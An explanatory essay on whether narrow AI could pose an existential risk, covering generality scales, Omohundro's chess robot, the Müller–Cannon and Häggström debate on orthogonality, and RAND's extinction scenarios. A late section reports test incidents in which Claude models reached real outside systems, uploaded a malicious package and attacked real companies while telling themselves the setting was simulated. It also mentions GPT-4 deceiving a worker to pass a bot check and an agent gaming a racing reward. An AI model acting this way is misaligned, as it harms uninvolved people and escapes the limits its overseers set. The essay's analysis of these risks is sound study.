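# Could narrow AI pose an existential risk?

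## What "narrow", "general" and "existential" mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Many of the scenarios that researchers discuss involve a machine that can do almost anything a person can do, and often much more. Many people doubt that anyone will build such a machine, and some of them conclude that the risk is imaginary. Whether they are right depends partly on what more limited systems could do, and partly on how strong the argument is that such a machine is impossible. The answers to both questions depend on a few terms that writers use differently.

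### Narrow AI and general capability

A narrow AI is competent in one or a few domains and cannot transfer that competence to unrelated tasks. The classic example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not hold a conversation about chess. A more useful example is AlphaFold, from the AI company Google DeepMind, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates it above the most capable scientists at that task, but it cannot summarise a paper about proteins.

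Narrow systems can be extremely good at what they do, so it helps to distinguish skill from breadth. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a grid called Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), with performance on one axis and generality on the other. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints a version of it. AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish are in the narrowest column, at the highest performance level, "superhuman".

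A general method need not produce a general system either. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the result as three almost identical systems with separate specialities, since the network that has learned Go cannot play chess. Programs that play many different games do exist, but they play nowhere near as well.

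General capability is competence across most of the tasks that humans can do, including unfamiliar ones. It comes in degrees. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put AGI at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and they ground this in a formal measure that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

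Here π is the system, and the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the system can expect on a task. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but a system raises it by doing better on more tasks, and the formula sets no threshold between narrow and general systems.

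A coarser scale, from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), is enough for practical purposes. It runs from G.0, no ability at any task, to G.5, ability at every human cognitive task. A system at G.1 masters one task, such as a single game. At G.2 it masters a family of closely related tasks, at G.3 several domains that call on different abilities, and at G.4 most human cognitive domains. Narrow AI covers roughly G.1 and G.2, and general capability begins at about G.4, which leaves a wide range between them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the original Levels of AGI grid for omitting this middle range, since it had only two columns, "narrow" and "general".

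Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

### Three ways of not being general

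People mean different things when they say that an AI system "isn't really general". Some mean that it works in only one domain, as AlphaFold does. Others mean that it covers many domains, but unevenly. Still others mean that it can answer questions but cannot act on its own.

Researchers often call AI systems with uneven abilities "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, and users have trouble telling in advance which is which. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI help substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, listed some typical weaknesses. Simple errors could derail a project with many steps, models still produced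 false statements, and AI could not yet run a robot well enough to do basic housework.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes a way to chart this unevenness. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plot the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can manage. Such a weakness would be a good reason not to call the system "general", but its scores on the other nine faculties could still be high.

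The ability to act is a separate matter. Besides generality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems on autonomy, meaning how far a system works without human direction, and on efficacy, which combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. They applied the scales to four systems (the two chatbots are long out of date, which does no harm to the comparison):

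| System | Generality (0–5) | Autonomy (0–5) | Efficacy (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The car is narrower than either chatbot but has more power to act. It can drive through city traffic without a driver, but it cannot write a letter. ChatGPT-3.5 could write one, but a person had to ask for it and then put it to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same generality rating as ChatGPT-3.5 but higher efficacy, largely because it has tools that let it operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and setting people give it.

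These ratings are judgement calls, but changing a few of them by a point wouldn't change the pattern. Evidence that a system works in only one domain doesn't tell us whether it acts unsupervised. A chatbot that can only answer questions may be able to do more as soon as a developer connects it to a browser. And a system can make many silly mistakes while still having great breadth and superhuman skill in some areas.

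The leading models of late 2026 are broad but uneven. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to be AGI. Asking about the dangers of AI without general capability therefore now means asking about both specialised systems such as AlphaFold and the gaps in what broad models can do.

### Two senses of "strong AI"

The phrase "strong AI" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it for the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, to which he had no objection. Both terms concern the relation between programs and minds, not how well a machine performs. In his thought experiment against strong AI, the answers are already as good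 as a native speaker's.

Later writers used "weak" and "strong" to describe capability instead. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for instance, lists "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, and its examples include chess programs and AlphaFold. "Strong AI" then naturally means a machine with human-level general ability. A computer that outperformed people at nearly every task but understood nothing would be strong AI in this later sense but not in Searle's.

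From here on, strong AI means AI with human-level general capability or more. Searle's sense, where it comes up, carries his name.

### Existential catastrophe

The standard meaning of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. For example, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, while a recession in one country is local and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. They threaten to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

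An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A large enough asteroid (Bostrom guesses 3 to 10 kilometres across) could cause extinction. Humanity could also permanently lose its potential while people survived. Ord's examples are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, such as a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow.

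A disaster from which humanity can recover falls outside the definition. Bostrom's example is a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which might destroy the cities it hit but would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. Researchers tend to call disasters on this scale global catastrophes, a term that *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes has no single precise definition.

Whether a catastrophe is existential depends more on its permanence than on its violence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe an outcome without any disaster, in which people hand so many decisions to AI systems that they permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. They might stay alive and even prosper, but the outcome would still be existential if they had no realistic way back. Because this test is demanding, Sienicki and Sienicki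 conclude that showing AI could cause severe disruption falls far short of showing it could cause an existential catastrophe.

The definition leaves some questions open. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge a catastrophe by how history actually turns out or by the prospects at the time and, if by the prospects, whether the loss that counts is of potential or of expected value. Suppose a disaster leaves civilisation one chance in a thousand of recovering. In one sense its potential survives, since it could recover, but nearly all of the expected value is gone. The definition also depends on who counts as "humanity". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that the word should include any new kinds of moral agents that people may give rise to, so the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by worthy successors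 would not automatically be a catastrophe.

For Bostrom, a risk exists if people cannot rule out the bad outcome given what they know, even if it was in fact impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people who ran it had to act on the knowledge they had.

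An existential risk factor is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the term from Ord and includes anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers. Such a war need not destroy civilisation, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to spend heavily on developing worse ones. So a person can deny that a technology is itself an existential risk and still think it is a serious risk factor.

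### The reasoning in two steps

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that many proposed scenarios for an AI catastrophe assume a machine with at least human-level general intelligence. People who have met only these scenarios, and who think such machines are impossible, have an obvious reason not to worry.

Sceptics have made a similar argument about the "intelligence explosion", a scenario in which machines design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) described sceptics who thought an explosion very unlikely and inferred that there was not much to worry about. She replied that she would expect general AI to be an existential risk even if she knew for certain that no explosion could happen.

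The argument about strong AI has the same structure, with general capability in the place of the explosion. Its first premise is the generality requirement, and any argument for its second premise is an impossibility argument:

1. An AI system can pose an existential risk only if it has general capability.
2. Nobody can build an AI system with general capability.

Therefore AI poses no existential risk.

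## The argument that only a general system could threaten humanity

People who accept the generality requirement don't often spell out why. Put as an argument, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To end humanity, an AI system would have to act outside its task, gain resources such as money, computing power or weapons, and defeat the people who tried to stop it.
2. A narrow system can do none of these things.

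Therefore a narrow system poses no existential risk.

The chess engine Stockfish illustrates the argument's appeal. It can only make chess moves. It cannot buy a faster computer, because that isn't a chess move, and it cannot outwit an engineer who wants to switch it off, because nothing in the program represents engineers or switches. Making it better at chess would not change this. RAND, an American research organisation, has drawn up a more careful list of the capabilities needed to cause extinction.

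*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that when developers specify a narrow system's task badly, the harm stays within a particular domain and is limited in scope, even when it is dire. It argues that the situation is vastly different with general systems and superintelligence.

The examples don't fit this claim very well. One program, which learned to collect points in a racing game by going in circles instead of finishing the race, is narrow. Another example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which hired a person online to get past a test that keeps bots out of websites, and told the person it had a vision impairment. A model that can do this isn't confined to one domain in any useful sense. Brookings seems to use "narrow" for everything short of human-level general intelligence. That makes the requirement much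 less reassuring, because "narrow" then includes very broad systems.

### Omohundro's chess robot

A well-known example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to show that even a chess-playing machine could be dangerous. He used it in a conference talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), and worked it out in more detail in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). His robot's only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It is rational in the sense that it always picks the action it expects to produce the most wins.

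If somebody wanted to unplug the chess robot, it would have a reason to prevent this, because an unplugged robot wins no games. If it expected the roboticist to keep trying, it would have a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. It would also play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it would have reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist being made to play draughts as well, since that would mean less chess, and it might copy itself as insurance. Omohundro compares the result to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

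He calls these tendencies "drives" because a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. The idea is better known as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that a sufficiently intelligent system will pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, improving itself and acquiring resources, almost regardless of its final goal.

The chess robot has a narrow goal but broad competence, so it isn't a counterexample to the generality requirement. To do what Omohundro describes, it has to know about power cables, bank security and the roboticist's intentions, and it has to be good at acting on that knowledge. Stockfish also has a narrow goal, but it lacks this broad competence.

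*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, makes a similar objection. A chess program looks through a "search space", the set of possibilities that its designers have defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. The project argues that it is impossible by definition for more computing power to lead the program outside it. One could reply that designers might give a program a larger search space that includes actions other than chess moves. The project answers that this begs the question, because such a program might of course find harmful strategies. The post adds that nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants kills its opponent after being taught chess.

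That is a good answer to Omohundro. It also leaves open the danger that somebody might attach the program to a drone, a danger that doesn't depend on how intelligent the program is.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turned the objection into a dilemma. They start from what they take to be the standard argument for existential risk from AI:

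- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control (the "singularity claim").
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the "orthogonality thesis").

Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have more or less any combination of intelligence and goals. A superintelligence could, for example, want to count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible. Without this premise, one might hope that a very intelligent machine would also be good.

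Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that these readings use "intelligence" in two different senses. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal without questioning the goal. That kind of intelligence can obviously serve any goal. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, which is human-like intelligence, but more of it. People, unlike an instrumental intelligence, can ask whether a goal is worth having, and they sometimes give it up.

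If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. A small table in the paper sets out the tension, question marks included:

| | Orthogonality thesis | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

A defender of the standard argument would have to show that one of the two doubtful pairings is sound. The generality requirement depends on only one of them, the pairing of instrumental intelligence with existential risk.

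Müller and Cannon point out that instrumental superintelligence already exists in a limited form, since AlphaGo and AlphaZero play far better than any human. These programs are not an existential risk, and greater skill at Go wouldn't make them one. A game program has no information about the rest of the world, or even about what the pieces look like, so it is unclear how it could affect anything outside the game.

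Their answer uses the idea of a frame, the set of considerations a system treats as relevant to its task. A chess program's frame is the 64 squares. Human players often move in and out of that frame. An adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. The adult may also stop playing because something more important has come up.

They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. This can take a lot of skill, but the problem, roughly to fight and stay alive, stays the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because what matters changes as the battle does, and she may decide to lose this battle to win the war. Calling both of them problem-solvers misses the difference between doing well within one way of framing a problem and moving among many.

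On this view, Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous when it starts considering electricity supplies and human opponents as well as chess moves. It has then widened its frame, as the general does. Müller and Cannon ask why a computer that can work out that killing people is relevant to winning couldn't also work out that the value of winning is relevant.

They illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, a massively improved AlphaGo with instrumental superintelligence. Believers in the standard argument have to suppose that some thoughts are open to it:

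- It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

They also have to assume that the system cannot have certain other thoughts. The paper lists ten of these, including that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing a person hurts them and should therefore be avoided, that some goals are better than others, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled way to separate the thoughts the system can have from those it can't.

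So a system that can't reason beyond the board poses no threat through its own planning, and one that can could also come to see that its goal is a bad one. They consider two ways to avoid this dilemma. Perhaps no goal is really better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover, or perhaps the machine would see what is right but feel no motivation to do it. They think either assumption would need a defence that nobody has given. They also admit, in passing, that there may be a continuum between the two kinds of intelligence, with some systems able to widen their frames a little, which would make the dilemma less sharp than it looks in the table.

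### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. When Omohundro's robot thinks about banks, it is still thinking about how to win at chess. It has many more means to choose from, but it hasn't acquired a second kind of intelligence.

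Häggström distinguishes a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a step towards something else. A superintelligence would constantly think about its instrumental goals. It could also think about its final goal, and sometimes it might, though he considers it an open question how often. The disagreement is about what would follow when it did.

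A superintelligent machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips might be prompted to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would judge both options by how many paperclips they would lead to. In nearly every situation, it would therefore keep its current goal. Researchers call this tendency goal integrity and usually list it among the convergent instrumental goals.

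There are exceptions. In one described by Häggström, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will lead to more paperclips. It has reflected on its final goal and abandoned it, using only that goal to make the decision.

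He then turns to the two lists of thoughts and finds that "accessible" is ambiguous. In a weak sense, it means that a system can consider whether a statement is true. Every statement on both lists is accessible to a superintelligence in this sense, because people can consider them all. In a strong sense, it means that the system can also conclude that the statement is true. More intelligence can make a statement less accessible in this sense. For example, a very intelligent agent will not come to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

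Häggström says the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false for an agent that cares only about winning at Go. For that agent, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing everyone has zero utility if it leaves the number of wins the same. The agent rejects the statement because it is intelligent enough to see this. If someone explains that killing everyone would cause suffering or break the Ten Commandments, the agent can agree and carry on, since it doesn't care about either.

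This would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent had to act on. Häggström takes that possibility seriously but is sceptical of it. He notes that it requires three contested philosophical positions to all be true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent who learns them will act accordingly. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that most of his reasoning fails if it is true, and that his defence of stable goals is somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Even if all three positions are true, humanity might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour its survival.

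### How much breadth a takeover needs

Häggström seems to have the stronger argument about goals. Müller and Cannon said that any line between the two lists would be arbitrary, but he has given a reason for drawing one. A machine whose final goal is to win can use that goal to work out what else would help it win. If it uses the same goal to judge whether winning is worth it, the answer will too easily be yes. Müller and Cannon can fairly reply that people do revise their goals. Häggström explains this by saying that people don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, and so they try out different ones. That is plausible, but it also means that the steadfast machine in his example is a theoretical construct. Whether a real AI system has a final goal in this sense depends on how people build it.

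Later work hasn't settled the matter. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sides with Häggström and argues that the appeal to moral reasoning misconstrues what it means for intelligence and goals to be independent. Goal integrity has drawn more criticism. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that dropping a goal isn't in itself irrational, because the agent can do everything the goal requires before the change and no longer has the goal afterward. Their argument doesn't assume moral realism. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether philosophers' existing accounts of what it is to "promote" a goal can support the dangerous forms of convergence.

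If these critics are right, a superintelligence might not protect its goals as strongly as Häggström expects. That would be only partly reassuring, because an agent that can change its goals without being irrational can also change them for the worse.

Häggström assumes that his machines are superintelligent, so his reply doesn't explain how a narrow system, such as a chess program, could become able to plan beyond its task. He has shown that breadth doesn't bring good goals with it, but he wasn't trying to show that a system could take over the world without breadth. Müller and Cannon are right, as is the Utrecht post, that a system that takes over by its own planning has to be able to plan about things outside its original task.

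How far outside is less clear, and the generality requirement is stricter here than the argument can justify. General capability means competence at *most* human tasks. A system that planned a takeover would need to understand the people who might stop it and the resources it wanted. It wouldn't need to be able to compose music, raise a child or mend a roof. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, such a system could conceivably sit at G.3, one step short of general capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, already had that rating. (It was nowhere near able to take over anything, but it wasn't its breadth that put it out of the running.)

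Anyone who hopes to combine the requirement with an impossibility argument would therefore have to rule out both a machine with human-level general capability and a machine with large gaps in its abilities that happened to be good at the dangerous things.

### What people can supply

A bigger problem with the argument is its premise that an AI system would have to act outside its task, gain resources and defeat countermeasures. A system that set out to end humanity by itself would have to do these things, but not everything that could contribute to the end of humanity would need to.

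An asteroid is an existential risk even though it has no general capability and doesn't plan, so something doesn't have to be versatile to threaten humanity. The claim that only a general AI system could do so therefore depends on the assumption that the danger would come from the system's own planning, as it does in Omohundro's story, and the argument includes no support for that assumption.

Each of the three abilities looks less necessary when people are involved. A system doesn't have to leave its task if the task is itself dangerous, such as choosing targets for a weapon. It doesn't have to acquire resources if its owners provide them. It may not have to defeat countermeasures either, because its owners may protect it, or because people have come to depend on it so heavily that they don't dare switch it off. Several narrow systems might also do together what none of them could do alone.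 In the small example of the Utrecht drone, the chess algorithm stays within its search space, but the opponent still dies because somebody put a weapon in that space.

A defender of the requirement could say that in such cases the people are the risk and the AI is only their tool. That distinction matters a great deal for some purposes, such as assigning blame. But whether to worry about AI depends on whether building it makes a catastrophe more likely, and a narrow system that gave a small group the means to kill everyone would do so even if the group made the plan. The defender would also have to allow that narrow AI could be an existential risk factor, and it would then no longer follow that there is nothing to worry about.

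Müller and Cannon concede much of this. After rejecting the standard argument, they write that the real problem is instrumental AI of great ability, which could do serious harm "if designed or used badly". They say this is perhaps a catastrophic risk, a wider category than existential risk, but they don't argue either way about whether bad design or use could cause extinction. Their paper examines one argument for existential risk, and they say at the end that there may be others they haven't considered.

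The gap in the argument doesn't prove that narrow AI is an existential risk. Perhaps no narrow system would make enough of a difference, even if determined people used it. That depends on what it takes to cause extinction, and analyzing the word "intelligence" can't settle the question.

### When a system leaves the exercise without noticing

Müller and Cannon's chess computer becomes dangerous by widening its frame, but some real incidents in 2026 suggest that a system can also do harm because its frame stays too narrow. Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, described these incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

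Anthropic had been testing how well its models could break into computers. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In four incidents, involving seven test runs and four models, Claude got into real systems belonging to outsiders.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers all over the world install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a real security company's database. (The damage was limited. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately examine new packages, and the repository removed this one in less than an hour.)

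Throughout the run, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, although the evidence indicated otherwise and the model was able to interpret it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet after only about 1% of its actions. At one point it remarked that the bot protection on the repository's registration page seemed like the real internet. In its next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

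The model reasoned within the frame of an exercise and treated everything it met as part of it, although a configuration error had connected it to the outside world. In Müller and Cannon's example, a chess computer has to reason beyond the game before it can hurt anyone. This model could cause harm without reasoning beyond its frame because people had accidentally given it outside access, and its failure to notice was part of the harm.

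That was only part of the story, though, and the other two incidents that Anthropic examined in depth complicate it. In one, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and attacked neighbouring systems on the network. It stopped later, when it recognised the name of a real company. The wider frame seems to have worked here, but not reliably. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it backed off every time.

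The model in the other incident, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target, and did not consider whether the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

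Mythos 5 also had a very wide frame when choosing means. While trying to upload its package, it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account, much like Omohundro's robot robbing a bank to pay for chess lessons. It could consider a wide range of means while giving little weight to how its actions would affect other people, a combination that Müller and Cannon found implausible and Häggström defended. Still, Mythos 5 is a poor match for Häggström's single-minded maximiser, because considerations other than the task did influence it when someone stated them plainly enough. When the researchers told it unambiguously that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, it stopped trying to upload the package by that route, although in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do so.

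Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other systems or tried to hide what they were doing. It attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It also judged the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

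All of these models were broad, and they needed that breadth to do what they did. A narrow system could not have gone looking for a phone number, so the incidents are no evidence that narrow AI can break out of a test. But a narrow system's reach also depends on what people connect it to, and it too can affect the world without recognising that it is doing so. The research model was at least able to consider the wider situation, and once, with some luck, it did. The chess algorithm in the Utrecht drone lacks that ability and would never recognise that its opponent was a person, so somebody else would have to stop it.

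## What causing extinction would require, and who could supply it

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to work out in detail how AI could kill every human being. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarised it for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

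They started out as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. A single convincing scenario would refute this, but it had to end in the death of everyone, not just the collapse of society.

### RAND's three scenarios

The team concluded that some people would most likely survive a nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. There aren't enough warheads to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even setting fire to the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

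Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 8 billion people to 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to complete lethality. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the team couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

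The last scenario was malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate overheating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. People could survive faster climate change of the ordinary kind by moving towards the poles, but a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. This scenario came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis about AI, and they called it a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis". But they admitted that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it, so it may hardly need AI.

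The three verdicts are less reassuring when taken together. The team noted that an attacker might combine methods, in which case a less lethal pathogen might be enough to cause extinction. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Still, they found that extinction wasn't plausible in any of the scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that the actor would face major constraints even then. The actor could be human or a machine.

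### The four requirements

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without humans. He says the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of them.

That is a sensible list for a machine acting alone. A narrow system would have almost nothing on it, but it might not have to:

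| Requirement | What a narrow system has | Who could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of causing extinction | Nothing, since it has no concept of extinction | A person or group that wants everyone dead |
| Control of key physical systems | Whatever people connect it to | The governments and companies that run those systems |
| Persuasion and concealment | At most a specialised skill, such as writing persuasive messages | Leaders who can give orders and keep secrets |
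| Carrying on without humans | Nothing, since it needs power and repairs | People, but only while they are alive |

Few people want everyone, including themselves, to die, but some do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose ideology was close to apocalyptic, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agents. An institution could also build a destructive rule into a machine without wanting the result. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the example of the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which has practically no intelligence and sets off its bombs in circumstances that somebody has programmed onto a tape. They think AI is more likely to cause mass deaths through flawed, not very intelligent systems than through superintelligent ones.

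Physical control is the easiest requirement for people to supply, because they already have it. The RAND team thought that an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to carry out a biological attack. People who planned such an attack themselves would not need the robots.

This weakens a reassurance that Richards and colleagues offer about rogue superintelligence. They describe "checkpoints" at which people could step in, for instance before anyone gives an AI control over weapons of mass destruction. Checkpoints defend well against a machine that acts against everyone's wishes, but much less well if the people in charge of them want the AI to have the weapons.

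Secrecy is harder to maintain. A government can order people to cooperate and can classify their work, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. A small group has fewer people to persuade but would struggle to hide a few hundred megatons of gas.

People can't fully supply the fourth requirement. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that AI depends on power plants run by humans and on chips that last about five to seven years and come from an extremely complicated supply chain. Human accomplices could keep a system running, but humanity wouldn't be extinct as long as they were alive.

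Some methods, though, would keep working without anyone to maintain them. A long-lived greenhouse gas keeps heating the planet after the factories that made it have closed. The Sociable's account of the study lists only three minimum capabilities for the geoengineering scenario, and surviving without humans isn't one of them. Vermeer's claim that an AI would need all four therefore looks too strong.

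Dependence on humans also protects people less from a narrow system than from a superintelligent one. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would presumably recognise that it needs people and try to preserve them. A narrow system can't recognise this, so it would carry out its part in causing extinction even though it would stop working when the power went out.

Causing extinction would still be difficult. Most of the obstacles that RAND found would also apply to human attackers, who would have to deal with the same 800,000 survivors.

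### Extinction or loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a reply the month after the study came out. It argued that an advanced AI would have no reason to restrict itself to the three methods RAND had picked. Its main objection was that RAND had asked the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their new subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace it chose.

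Part of this disagreement is about what counts as existential risk. RAND studied extinction and deliberately left out everything short of it. The Observatory considered existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control even if everybody survives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction, because most of the debate about AI concerns extinction. By that definition, RAND used the right threshold. By Bostrom's and Ord's wider definition, RAND could be correct about every scenario and still have missed much of the risk. For example, RAND's conclusion that some people would survive the nuclear scenario answers the question about extinction, but not whether the survivors could ever rebuild a civilisation.

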